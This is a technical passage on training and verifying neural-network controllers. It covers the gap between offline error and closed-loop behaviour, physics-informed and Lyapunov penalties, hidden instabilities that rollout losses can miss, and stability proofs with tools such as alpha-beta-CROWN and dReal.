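Displacement error did better at telling good controllers from bad ones in *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from recordings of 15 busy intersections in Beijing. The network controls the simulated car, while other road users follow their recorded paths.

| System | Average displacement error | Trips completed in the loop |
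|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% |

The offline error clearly separates the two weak systems from the other three, but among those three it ranks the best driver last. AD-MLP plans from the car's own past motion, without seeing the road. It had scored well on an older dataset, nuScenes, where most of the driving is simple enough to extrapolate. Extrapolation fails at intersections, and the offline error shows that failure.

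Yu and colleagues also scored UniAD checkpoints from different stages of training. The displacement error followed a different trend from the success rate. The offline collision rate, which measures how often the planned paths would have hit something, followed the success rate but fluctuated much more.

### A good model of the plant can make a bad controller

The same problem arises when the network predicts the plant's behaviour and a planner chooses the commands. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, researchers call it objective mismatch. The model is trained to predict the next state, but the system is meant to earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues examined 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. They scored each model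 by its likelihood, which is related to squared error but also accounts for the model's stated uncertainty. Models with better scores on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend for scores on data spread over the whole range of states.

They also searched for an accurate model that gave poor control. They started with a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on validation data improved slightly. This search shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

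*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains why a more accurate model may not produce a better controller. An agent that seeks high predicted reward may be drawn to the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. With a poor model, it may avoid the states where the model is wrong, and so perform well. The paper proposes training the model and the controller on one shared objective. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys this and other remedies, and describes the best way to learn the model as an unresolved question.

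As a simpler remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave training examples less weight the further they lay from the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but models trained too narrowly around that trajectory did worse because the real run strayed from it. This fits with Codevilla and colleagues' result for the side cameras. Data on and around the path that the loop will take are more useful than data from the ideal path alone or data spread evenly over all states.

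### Weighting the error by its effect on the loop

Control engineers had met this problem earlier and studied it under the name identification for control. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook citing 1995 work by Van den Hof and Schrama, compares two loops that share the same controller. The design loop contains the model, and the true loop contains the real plant. The aim is to fit the model so that the two loops behave alike.

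For a linear loop, a little algebra shows which model errors matter. At each frequency, let G be the plant's response to a force, Ĝ the model's, and C the controller's response to the measured output. A load moves the output of the true loop by G/(1 + CG) and that of the design loop by Ĝ/(1 + CĜ). The difference is

(G − Ĝ) / ((1 + CG)(1 + CĜ))

The loop suppresses the model error where feedback is strong, because CG is large there. It magnifies the error where CG is close to −1, the point at which a loop becomes unstable, because the denominator is small.

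Suppose a model of the track wrongly attaches the mass to a weak spring of 0.01 newtons per metre. After a steady push of 1 N for 100 seconds, the real mass has travelled 5,000 m, but the model predicts 184 m. Under the reference controller, the mistake hardly matters. After a 1 m step in the target, the model predicts that the mass will settle at 0.99 m instead of 1 m. In a second case, the real loop has the one-second delay that, as described earlier, makes it unstable. The model has no spring this time, but it omits the delay. For the same push, it predicts 5,000 m and the mass travels 4,900 m, an error of only 2%, yet it wrongly predicts a well-damped loop.

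The weighting contains the true plant, which is unknown, and the controller, which the engineer designs only after fitting the model. Engineers therefore alternate between fitting a model and designing a controller. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a case at an industrial mill. The engineers compared the designed performance with what they achieved, used the difference to weight the next design, and rejected the resulting controller after a trial. But that controller acted on faster motions than its predecessor, so running it produced more informative data. A new model fitted to those data led to a controller that the mill accepted.

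### How to use an offline score

Offline scores are most useful for screening out networks that are much worse than the rest. Wang and colleagues cite a supporting result from Waymo, a self-driving company. Within one family of networks, offline loss and failures in the loop both fell along a power law as data and computing power grew. This is consistent with the star simulation, where networks trained by the same recipe differed mainly by chance. A large increase in training can improve both measures, but a 1% difference in offline score between two checkpoints may not show which is the better controller.

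Screening is safest when the developer trains all the candidates for the same task and range of states and scores them on the same data. The core networks in the star simulation had more than six times the error of the broad ones, so screening by error would have rejected the group that lasted longer. When Thümmler and Kuroda first scored each network on its own test data, lower error seemed to go with longer survival, but the core networks' test data came from just two easy cells.

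Networks that pass the offline screen then need to be compared in the loop, and one training run of each is not enough. Thümmler and Kuroda had concluded from single runs that doubling the width of their networks did harm, but the difference disappeared when they trained five networks of each width. The choice of closed-loop measure matters too. In Codevilla and colleagues' simulations, the distance driven between infractions had a correlation of only 0.44 with the share of the route completed, so the network that gets furthest may not be the safest.

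## Do physics-informed losses close the gap?

Running every candidate in the loop sorts good controllers from bad ones only after training. Engineers can also change what training minimises, in the hope that fewer bad ones come out. A physics-informed loss adds to the data error a penalty for breaking a known equation or a required behaviour:

total loss = data error + λ · penalty

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. Some penalties concern only the plant, while others involve the controller or the whole loop. What a penalty covers determines whether it can detect a network like A, which damps the mass too weakly, or C, which makes it unstable.

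### Breaking the plant's equation

A basic physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a time as input and returns the state of a system at that time. During training, software differentiates the output with respect to time and compares the result with the system's equation of motion at chosen instants, called collocation points. The comparison needs no measurements, so the points can lie anywhere. A version for control, PINC (physics-informed neural network with control), also takes a starting state and a command. The command stays constant over a short step, and the network predicts the state at any time within that step. To predict further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next starting state.

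Ito and Wasa (2025), in *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, train a model of this kind with the loss

L = (1/N) Σᵢ |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ|² + λ · (1/M) Σⱼ |∂x̂ⱼ/∂t − f(x̂ⱼ, uⱼ)|²

The first sum compares N predicted states x̂ with measured states x. The second measures how far the predicted motion departs from the plant's equation f at M collocation points.

The equation for the unloaded mass on the track is x'' = u. The motion under the reference controller and the growing oscillation under C both satisfy it, because Newton's law holds whether or not the loop is stable. The second sum is therefore zero for the motions under A, B and C, and cannot detect wrong damping.

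The penalty can correct a model of the plant, though. As described earlier, fitting x'' = b·u to logs of normal operation gave b near zero, when the right value is 1. The data error on those logs is about b². If the commands at the collocation points have a mean square of 1, the penalty is (b − 1)², and the total loss b² + λ(b − 1)² is smallest at b = λ/(1 + λ). The fitted b is then 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.99 for λ = 100.

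An equation of motion also doesn't determine which command to use. In *Neural Architectures as Functional Priors in Physics-Informed Control Problems*, Rubio Herranz, López Hernández and López Montes (2026) trained pairs of networks, one for the state and one for the command, to bring an electrical circuit to rest within a fixed time. They tried four combinations of architectures with the same loss function and loss weights. All four brought the charge and current within 0.0025 of zero, but the energy of the command ranged from 0.29 to 1.04, and the theoretical minimum was 0.037. The loss penalized energy, but with too small a weight to determine the command.

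### Breaking the equation of optimal control

The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation does involve the controller. It describes V, the lowest cost still to be paid from a given state. For the mass with the target at zero and the cost ∫(x² + u²) dt, it is

min over u of [x² + u² + v·∂V/∂x + u·∂V/∂v] = 0

The best command is u = −½·∂V/∂v, and substituting it leaves

x² + v·∂V/∂x − ¼(∂V/∂v)² = 0

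A network can approximate V, with the mean square of the left-hand side as the penalty.

The function V = gx² + 2xv + gv² shows how this penalty responds to a wrong velocity gain g. It gives the command −x − gv and makes the left-hand side equal to (2 − g²)v². At a speed of 1 m/s, this is 0.04 for the reference controller, 1.84 for A and 1.99 for C. The penalty needs no expert commands, so training can evaluate it at 1 m/s even though the records contain no such speeds.

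But the penalty depends on g², so a gain and its negative get the same penalty. It is zero for g = √2, the optimal controller, and also for g = −√2, which makes oscillations double in amplitude about every second. With the negative gain, V is negative away from the target, which is impossible for a cost made of squares. The engineer therefore has to impose V ≥ 0 as well, or start from a cost function known to be positive, as the QRnet design described earlier does.

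Tracking a moving target has its own equations, with a similar limit. Mengozzi, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Nonlinear Output Regulation*, trained a network to make a simulated helicopter follow a platform heaving on waves. For each platform state w, the network returns the helicopter state π(w) that matches the platform and the command c(w) that should keep it there. The penalty is

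|dπ/dt − f(π, c, w)| + |h(π, w)|

where f is the helicopter's equation of motion and h the tracking error. If the penalty is zero everywhere, a helicopter already on the right motion stays on it. Whether it returns after a gust depends on a separate feedback law, whose gains Mengozzi and colleagues set by hand. They started their runs on the learned motion. The median error was about a centimetre, but some runs with large, fast waves diverged. Mengozzi and colleagues attribute this to the helicopter's inertia and limited actuators. Without trying other feedback gains, they can't exclude the feedback law as the cause.

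### Wrong slopes and rising energy

If the reference controller's derivatives are available, training can match them along with the commands:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ |ûᵢ − uᵢ|² + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ |∂ûᵢ/∂x − ∂uᵢ/∂x|²

Here x stands for the whole state. A's velocity slope is wrong by 1 in every record, so its penalty is 1, although its MSE is 0.0001. C's penalty is 2.25 and B's is zero. With this penalty, the slow records are enough to rank B first. The contrived network with a fine ripple in velocity, whose MSE was only 0.000002, gets a penalty of about 1.8.

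This is the idea behind Taylor series imitation learning. The penalty measures distance from the expert, not how badly the controller behaves. A velocity gain of 2.4 has the same penalty as A's 0.4, but it gives a damping ratio of 1.2 and no overshoot.

A Lyapunov penalty measures stability more directly. For an energy-like function W of the state, it averages

max(0, W' + 2αW), where W' = ∇W · f(x, û(x))

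over chosen states. The rate W' contains both the plant and the network. If the penalty is zero everywhere, W shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2αt).

The penalty depends on the choice of W. If W is the mass's energy, ½v² + ½x², and α = 0, the penalty is zero for A, which is stable, and 0.1v² for C, which is unstable. If W is the function used earlier for the error bound, 1.414x² + xv + 0.714v², A is penalised even though it is stable, because W rises at a rate of 0.43v² as the mass passes the target. Engineers can avoid such false alarms by training W together with the controller. They can also penalise weak damping by raising α, which requires W to decay faster. Motions under A shrink as exp(−0.2t), so no quadratic W can satisfy the condition for A with α above 0.2, whereas the reference controller allows values up to 0.7.

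### Penalising poor runs

A rollout loss scores whole simulated runs. The simplest is the integral of the squared tracking error after a step. For a 1 m step and a loop with ω₀ = 1, it is

∫(r − x)² dt = ζ + 1/(4ζ)

which gives 1.06 for the reference controller and 1.45 for A. For C the integral has no finite value, and it reaches 33 in the first 20 seconds.

This loss detects weak damping, but minimising it doesn't produce the damping an engineer would choose. If only the velocity gain can vary, the minimum lies at ζ = 0.5, where the overshoot is 16%, above the 10% limit in the cruise-control example. An explicit penalty such as max(0, Mp − 0.1)², where Mp is the overshoot in the simulated run, corrects this. It is zero for the reference controller and 0.18 for A. The engineer can also compute the damping ratio from the linearised loop and penalise values below 0.59, though this controls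 the behaviour only near the equilibrium.

| Measure | Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE on the slow records | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.000225 |
| Departure from the plant's equation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left side of the HJB equation at x = 0, v = 1 | 0.04 | 1.84 | 0.04 | 1.99 |
| Squared slope error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Energy gained per second at v = 1 | none | none | none | 0.1 |
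| Squared tracking error over 20 s | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 33 |

B's tracking score is slightly better than the reference controller's because its bias happens to push in the direction of the step. For a step in the opposite direction, the score is 1.08. A rollout loss therefore needs runs with steps in several directions, and of several sizes if the loop is nonlinear.

### Choosing the weight

*Dual-Network PINNs for Optimal Control* (Tahimi and Vieira da Silva Junior, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the weight λ. The plant is a mass with a spring and damper, which has to move from 1 m to rest at zero in 5 seconds. One network gives the position over time, another the force, and the loss is the cost of the motion plus λ times the squared departure from the plant's equation. In early runs without the extra weight, the optimiser reached costs substantially below the true minimum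 by violating the equation, so no real mass could follow the motions it found. Tahimi and Vieira da Silva Junior settled on λ = 1,000 after a few trial runs, which gave a cost of 0.68716, against a reference value of 0.68723.

With any finite weight λ, training can still lower the total loss by breaking the equation slightly. Suppose breaking it by a small amount ε lowers the cost by s·ε. Minimising −s·ε + λ·ε² gives ε = s/(2λ), which shrinks as λ grows but doesn't reach zero. That may be why even the final cost is slightly below the reference value. An alternative is to build a condition into the network, as Tahimi and Vieira da Silva Junior did for the start and end of the motion. They multiplied the position network's output by a function that vanishes at both times, so the required positions and velocities hold exactly whatever the network's weights.

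A large λ is also risky if the equation is wrong. If the mass now weighs 2 kg but the penalty still assumes 1 kg, the true b is 0.5, and a large λ pushes the fitted b towards 1 even with clean data. An engineer who trusted the model and kept the reference controller would expect an overshoot of 4.6% and get about 17%. In the earlier example, a large λ helped because the data were misleading and the equation was right. The engineer can't tell which case applies from the size of the loss alone.

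Even a penalty on the right quantity has little effect if training evaluates it in the wrong states. On the slow records, C gains energy at an average rate of 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001. Adding that to its MSE with λ = 1 gives 0.000235, still below B's MSE. If training evaluates the penalty at speeds spread evenly up to 1 m/s, C's average rate rises to 0.033 and dominates the loss. Evaluating the penalty at such points takes little compute in two dimensions, but in higher dimensions the points can miss the states where the condition fails, just as a test set can miss a large error.

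### What the experiments compared

Training the same controller with and without a physics term, then running both in the loop, would show what the term contributes to control. Amer, Felsager and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling of Underwater Vehicles using Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Control*, compared only prediction. They trained PINC models of a small underwater vehicle on 400 simulated runs of 5.2 seconds each, and measured how long the predicted position stayed within 5 cm of the true one. Models trained with the physics penalty stayed accurate for longer than models trained on data alone. Adding a penalty on predictions several steps ahead gave no consistent further improvement and sometimes made predictions worse.

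Amer and colleagues kept any one penalty from dominating the others by rescaling each penalty's gradient to the size of the data error's gradient before applying hand-set weights. The network's design also mattered. When they removed the connection that adds the network's output to the current state, the one-step error rose more than 10,000-fold.

The simulator used the same equations as the penalty, so the penalty's physics was exactly right, which it would not be for a real vehicle. Each experiment also used a single random seed. The commands followed fixed patterns, and no controller acted on the predictions, so the study doesn't show whether better prediction would improve control.

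Ito and Wasa did test their physics-informed model in a closed loop. Every 0.2 seconds, an optimiser uses the model to choose the three gains of a PID controller, reducing the predicted tracking error plus a penalty on large gains. On a simulated mass with a spring and damper, the model's position error averaged 0.0006 m. The controller followed step changes in the target to within 0.001 to 0.01 m, while a PID controller with fixed gains kept oscillating with errors of about 0.1 m. The baseline result is puzzling, because those fixed gains should give a stable loop in which oscillations decay with a damping ratio of about 0.4.

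The good tracking hid a problem. If the gains are held constant, this loop is stable only if

(K_d + D)(K_p + K) > M·K_i

where K_p, K_i and K_d are the gains on the error, its running total and its rate of change, and M, K and D are the mass, stiffness and damping of the plant. After about 20 seconds, the optimised gains no longer guaranteed this. Ito and Wasa froze them at 25 seconds and added a constant force of 0.3 N, and the mass diverged.

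The penalty on large gains probably contributed. Once the plant is at rest on its target, K_p and K_d no longer affect the tracking error, so the optimiser can lower its loss by shrinking them. Ito and Wasa derive this effect for a robot arm. In the mass example, if both gains fell to zero, the loop would be stable only for K_i below 0.5, given the plant's own values (M = K = 1, D = 0.5).

Ito and Wasa then added a term that rises steeply as the gains approach the limit of the inequality. In the same freezing test, the loop stayed stable and tracked the target more accurately than before. The controller already relied on a physics-informed model, so the improvement came from the explicit stability condition. Such a condition is easy to write down for a linear plant with three gains, but Ito and Wasa describe it as typically intractable for nonlinear plants like their robot arm.

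The strongest practical result comes from a power plant. *Fault-Tolerant Temperature Control of HRSG Superheaters* (Fanoodi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that regulates steam temperature by spraying water into the steam through a valve that leaks. A network adjusts two feedback gains and a third gain on the gas turbine's exhaust temperature, which gives early warning of a change. The network's loss is the temperature error plus a term for departure from the plant's equations. In simulations based on plant data, the root-mean-square temperature error fell from 4.8 to 1.7 °C. In a test at the Pareh-Sar plant in Iran in December 2023, the steam overshot its target by 1.2 °C during a load increase of about 25 MW. In a similar test that May, the old controller had overshot by about 6 °C and set off an alarm.

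The old controller had fixed gains and no exhaust-temperature signal, so the improvement could come from the signal, the changing gains or the physics term. Fanoodi and colleagues report that adding the signal with a fixed gain made little difference in preliminary simulations. That points to the changing gains, but they report no run of the network without the physics term. Their stability argument is weaker than the field result. They claim in the abstract that the temperature error converges to zero, but their theorem states only that it stays bounded. They also change the sign of a term in the squared weight error from positive to negative between consecutive steps of the proof, without justification.

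Aarnoudse, Kon and colleagues (2024), in *Control-relevant neural networks for feedforward control with preview*, changed only the loss and compared the results in the loop. Their network computes a feedforward command, which depends on the target and not on measurements, and a fixed feedback controller corrects the rest. If f* is the ideal feedforward command and f̂ the network's, they replace the plain squared error |f* − f̂|² by

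|SP·(f* − f̂)|²

where SP is the loop's response to a force, so that errors count according to the tracking error they cause.

They illustrate the difference with two masses, of 1 and 5 units, joined by a spring, and a simple model that treats them as one. The target moves slowly, apart from a tiny ripple at 20 cycles per second. Following that ripple takes large forces, which dominate the plain squared error. At that frequency the masses move in opposite directions, so the force has the opposite sign to the one a single mass would need. The plain fit therefore gives a mass of −1.12, and tracking is worse than with no feedforward at all. The weighted fit gives 5.94, close to the true total of 6, and the tracking error almost vanishes. A wrong feedforward command can't destabilise this loop, so the example concerns accuracy only.

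| Study | Added term | Compared with and without it? | Did the trained part react to measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amer and colleagues | plant's equation | yes | no controller |
| Tahimi and Vieira da Silva Junior | plant's equation | different weights | no, fixed schedule |
| Ito and Wasa | plant's equation | no | yes |
| Ito and Wasa | stability condition | yes | yes |
| Fanoodi and colleagues | plant's equation | no | yes |
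| Mengozzi and colleagues | tracking equations | no | feedback set by hand |
| Aarnoudse and colleagues | weighting by effect on the loop | yes | no, separate feedback |

Only Ito and Wasa's stability condition has "yes" in both columns. None of these studies isolates the effect of a plant-equation penalty on closed-loop behaviour.

### A perfect tracking score with a hidden instability

Rollout losses come closest to what an engineer wants, but optimising one can destroy stability. Sznaier and Bozdag (2025), in *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems*, show this with about the simplest unstable plant there is:

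y_next = 1.1y + u

The target jumps from zero to r₀ and later returns. The loss is the size of the tracking error, √(Σe²), where e is the target minus y. Among linear controllers that keep the whole loop stable, the best achieves 1.1·√2·r₀, or about 1.56r₀. Direct optimisation finds a controller that achieves √2·r₀, about 1.41r₀:

u_k = u_{k−1} + e_k − 1.1e_{k−1}

With this controller, the output reaches each new target one step after the jump, which is as fast as the plant allows. But if a small disturbance pushes the output off target, the deviation grows by 10% per step unless corrected. Each error is then 1.1 times the previous one, so the terms e_k and −1.1e_{k−1} cancel and the controller doesn't respond. A deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 73 steps. The loop responds perfectly to the target but lacks internal stability, which means that some disturbance inside the loop grows without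 limit.

A neural network can learn the same flaw. Sznaier and Bozdag trained one with two hidden neurons to minimise the tracking error, and it reached the score of 1.41r₀. When they added noise to its commands, the output grew without bound. They also prove that every continuous controller with finite memory has this flaw if it achieves this score and keeps its response to the target bounded.

Penalising large commands doesn't help, because the optimised controller still cancels the growing motion. Adding noise to the target during training doesn't help either. Adding noise to the command does help, because it sets off the hidden motion, which then shows up in the loss, but tracking was 25% worse. The right place for the noise depends on the plant. For a second plant, training with noise on the command produced a controller whose commands grew without limit after a disturbance to the target.

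Sznaier and Bozdag also tried training a simple stabilising controller first, then adding a second network to improve performance. In their example, the combination was internally stable and nearly optimal. The Burgers-flow designs with a built-in linear regulator take a similar approach. The method suits minimum-phase plants (those whose inverse is stable), and the engineer still has to find the first controller.

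The mass on the track doesn't have this hidden motion. A, B and C have no memory, and a step in the target sets off the loop's only oscillation, so the step-response loss exposes C. In a larger loop, the engineer can start simulated runs from many disturbed states and add disturbances at every point where they could enter.

### Making a later proof easier

If an engineer plans to prove stability afterwards, training only has to produce a network for which that proof is likely to succeed. Physics-informed penalties can help with this in two ways.

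First, physics-informed losses can make the network smoother. The position ripple described earlier had slopes of up to 2, and finding its largest error to within 0.001 took about six million test states in two dimensions. If a derivative penalty reduced the largest slope of the error to 0.1, the test states could be 20 times further apart, and 15,000 would be enough.

Second, they can leave a margin. Suppose that W' is at most −ε at every point of a grid, that no state in the region is further than h from a grid point, and that W' changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then everywhere in the region

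W' ≤ −ε + M·h

and W decreases wherever h is smaller than ε/M. Training with a penalty on W' + ε instead of W' aims for that margin from the start, and a larger margin allows a coarser grid. Near the target the method needs a supplement, because W' is zero at an equilibrium and no fixed margin can hold there.

A low average penalty guarantees neither benefit. The slope limits must hold throughout the region, so the engineer has to derive them from the trained weights and the plant model. The condition on W' must hold at every grid point, including any not used in training.

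## How is the stability of a trained controller proved?

A training penalty measures a condition only at chosen states, but a proof must also cover the states between them. Engineers usually start with the equilibrium, because checking that single state takes little computing and immediately rules out a network like C. To prove that the loop also returns to equilibrium from further away, they need a Lyapunov function and a program that can verify an inequality at every point of a region. In what follows, the target is at x = 0 and there is no load.

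### Eigenvalues at the equilibrium

A bias like B's moves the equilibrium, so the engineer first finds it by solving f(x, û(x)) = 0 numerically, starting from the target. The engineer then computes the network's slopes there, using the same software that computes derivatives for training, and puts them into the matrix of the linearised loop. If all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If any has a positive real part, it is unstable. If none is positive but at least one is exactly zero, stability depends on the curvature that the linearisation leaves out. For a controller that acts in fixed time steps, the eigenvalues of the one-step matrix must all have absolute values below 1.

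The check scales well. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues ran it for every network that controlled their flow with 64 state variables. But it requires the network's output to have a tangent at the equilibrium. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so their output has kinks. If the equilibrium lies on a kink, the slopes differ from one side to the other, and the eigenvalues of a single matrix don't describe the loop.

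The result also holds only for small enough disturbances, without any indication of how small. Consider a contrived network D:

û = −x − 1.4v + 1.4v³

D's MSE on the slow records is about 5 × 10⁻¹², far lower than any earlier network's. The cubic term has zero slope at the target, so D's eigenvalues are exactly those of the reference controller. But above 1 m/s the cubic term outweighs the friction term, and the network pushes the mass in the direction it is already moving. If a knock sends the mass through the target at 1.2 m/s, the mass never returns.

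### Lyapunov's conditions

A Lyapunov function V proves more than the eigenvalues do because it applies to a whole region around the equilibrium. V must be zero at the equilibrium. Everywhere else in the region, V must be positive and its rate of change along the motion, V', must be negative.

A trajectory could leave the region where these conditions hold while V is still falling, so the whole region may not be a region of attraction. Engineers therefore look for a sublevel set, the set of all states where V is below some value ρ, that fits inside the region. A trajectory that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would have to rise to ρ.

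For D, the energy ½x² + ½v² changes at the rate −1.4v²(1 − v²), which is negative at all speeds between 0 and 1 m/s. Speeds in the disc x² + v² < 1 are always below 1 m/s, so no motion that starts in the disc can leave it. The energy stops falling for an instant whenever the mass reverses direction, but the spring term sets the mass moving again, and a standard extension of Lyapunov's theorem covers this case. Every motion that starts in the disc therefore returns to the target.

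Another choice of V gives a smaller region. The reference controller's function, W = 1.414x² + xv + 0.714v², proves a return under D only where W < 0.34. That region includes starts from the target at up to 0.69 m/s, compared with 1 m/s when V is the energy. A certified region always lies inside the true one, which may be larger.

With the wrong V, a proof can fail although the loop is stable. W fails for network A, as described earlier, because it rises whenever the mass passes the target. But take

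V = 2.7x² + xv + 2.5v²

which is the quadratic form of P = [[2.7, 0.5], [0.5, 2.5]]. Under A, V' is exactly −(x² + v²), so A's loop is asymptotically stable from every start.

For a linear loop, nobody has to guess. With velocity gain g, the function

V = (g/2 + 1/g)x² + xv + v²/g

always satisfies V' = −(x² + v²). Setting g = 1.4 gives W, and g = 0.4 gives the function that works for A. For C, with g = −0.1, the first and last coefficients are about −10, so V is negative. That does prove instability. In a stable loop V would equal the total of x² + v² over the rest of the motion, which can't be negative. A nonlinear network offers no such equation to solve, and a failed search for V leaves the question open.

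### A stable loop can still overshoot

Controller A has a valid stability certificate but still overshoots by 53% after a step. V combines position and speed, so it can fall steadily while the mass swings back and forth through the target.

Requiring a minimum decay rate is a stricter test. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on verifying controllers, use the condition

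V' ≤ −κV

Because V grows with the square of the distance, the distance then shrinks as exp(−κt/2). Suppose the engineer wants it to shrink at least as fast as exp(−0.5t), so κ = 1. For the mass, the function x² + gxv + v² satisfies V' = −gV exactly for any g between 0 and 2. The reference controller passes because its V' is −1.4V, but A fails because its V' is only −0.4V, and no other quadratic V would make A pass, as noted earlier.

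This works as a test of damping only because all these loops have the same natural frequency. A stiffer loop with ω₀ = 10 and ζ = 0.05 also decays as exp(−0.5t) but overshoots by 85%.

### Proving an inequality over a whole box

For a linear loop, a few lines of algebra prove that V' < 0 at every state, but proving this for a network with thousands of weights requires software. Li and colleagues' tutorial covers one widely used program, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN). The program takes a box (a lower and an upper limit for each state variable) and tries to prove that a function F is positive everywhere in the box.

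A single neuron is enough to show the method. Suppose a network makes the damping of the mass depend on its speed, so that û = −x − g(v)·v with

g(v) = 0.6 − v + 2·ReLU(v − 0.5)

for speeds from 0 to 1 m/s. The energy falls at the rate g(v)·v², so the aim is to prove g > 0. (The true minimum is 0.1, at 0.5 m/s.)

The neuron's input z = v − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For a range from ℓ to u that includes zero, two straight lines enclose the neuron's output:

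αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Since the neuron enters g with a plus sign, the lower line gives a lower bound on g:

g ≥ 0.6 − v + 2α(v − 0.5)

With α = 0 this is 0.6 − v, which falls to −0.4 at v = 1. The bound is negative, so it proves nothing, but it doesn't show a violation either.

The program can now split the box at v = 0.5. In the lower half the neuron is off and g = 0.6 − v. In the upper half it is on and g = v − 0.4. In both halves g is at least 0.1, which completes the proof. Alternatively, the program can avoid splitting by using a better line. With α = 0.5 the terms in v cancel, so g ≥ 0.1 for the whole box. The α in the program's name refers to this optimisation of the lines, and the β refers to a way of including splits on individual neurons in the bounds.

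In a real problem, F contains the plant's equations, the controller and V. The program breaks F into elementary operations and bounds each one above and below with linear functions, such as tangents and chords for a sine, or planes for a product of two variables. It then works backwards from F to the state variables, substituting one bound at a time and choosing the lower or upper bound according to the sign of the coefficient. The result is a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box and reaches its minimum at a corner.

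Working backwards accounts for variables that occur more than once. For v between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic bounds v − v only between −1 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of v as unrelated. With linear bounds, the two occurrences cancel. For continuous-time loops, F also contains the gradient of V, so the program adds the derivative calculation to the list of operations. The same bounds can enclose every state the loop can reach in one step.

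The program typically starts by trying to disprove the claim. It moves a batch of states in the direction that makes F smaller, and stops if it finds one where F is not positive. If it finds none, it computes one bound for the whole box, then splits every undecided box in two. It may cut the longest side, or the side along which the linear bound changes most. Graphics processors can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

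The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does with a grid of test states. Halving every side of a box once gives 64 boxes in six dimensions and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in the 64 dimensions of the Burgers-type flow.

### Fitting the region into a box

The program works on boxes, but a sublevel set of V usually has curved edges. Earlier methods required V to fall in the whole box and then took the largest sublevel set that fitted inside. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, point out that this demands too much, because V needn't fall in the corners outside the set. For a loop that acts in time steps, they check instead that every state in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

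- V falls by at least the fraction κ in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.
- V is at least ρ, so the state lies outside the region to be certified.

The certified region can also be larger, because it can now extend to the edges of the box. In an example by Yang and colleagues, two independent variables each shrink by 10% per step. Every starting point in the square from −1 to 1 converges to the origin, and the new conditions certify the whole square. With V = x₁² + x₂², the older method certifies only the circle inside it, or 79% of the area.

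Continuous time has no next step to check, so Li and colleagues require that the motion doesn't point outwards wherever the sublevel set touches the edge of the box.

### The gap at the target

V' is zero at the equilibrium, so no program can prove it negative there, and it is only slightly negative nearby. For A, with the V that works, V' is −0.01 at a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium and −0.000001 at a distance of 0.001. Boxes half as far from the equilibrium must therefore be about half as wide. However many times the program splits the boxes, some box touching the equilibrium remains undecided.

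Most methods don't check the decay condition in a small set around the target. Li and colleagues check it only where V lies between c₁ and c₂. This proves that every motion starting with V below c₂ reaches the inner set, V ≤ c₁, in finite time and stays there. It doesn't prove that the motion settles at the target, because the motion could circle forever inside the inner set, as the mass did under the network with the fine ripple in velocity.

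The eigenvalue check can cover the neighbourhood of the equilibrium that a solver leaves out. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, a 2026 study of an iron ball held up by a magnet, uses the solver dReal to prove the Lyapunov conditions away from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, it relies on the eigenvalues of the linearised loop, which all have negative real parts, the largest being −7.48.

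An eigenvalue check alone guarantees stability only in some neighbourhood of the target, which may be smaller than the part left out, so the engineer also has to bound the nonlinear terms that the linearisation ignores. At a distance d from the target, the reference loop contributes −d² to W', and D's cubic term adds at most 2.1d⁴. The sum is negative at every distance between zero and 0.69, so the part left out is fully covered.

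Yang and colleagues make verification easier by designing the networks so that only the decrease of V has to be checked. They make the target an equilibrium in the same way as u-QRnet, and construct V to be zero there and positive elsewhere. They also change the splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, where the bounds have to be tightest.

### Other ways to prove the same condition

**Solvers for logical formulas.** An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver such as dReal searches for a state that violates the conditions, and reports a proof if none exists. It accepts sines, exponentials and most other functions, so it is convenient for small problems. Its numerical tolerance makes it unreliable close to the equilibrium, where the conditions hold by only a tiny margin. SMT solvers also slow down quickly as formulas grow. According to Yang and colleagues, an early SMT-based method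 struggled with systems of more than two state variables.

**Mixed-integer programs.** For a network of ReLU neurons, the engineer can describe each neuron exactly with a variable a that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). If the input z lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a)

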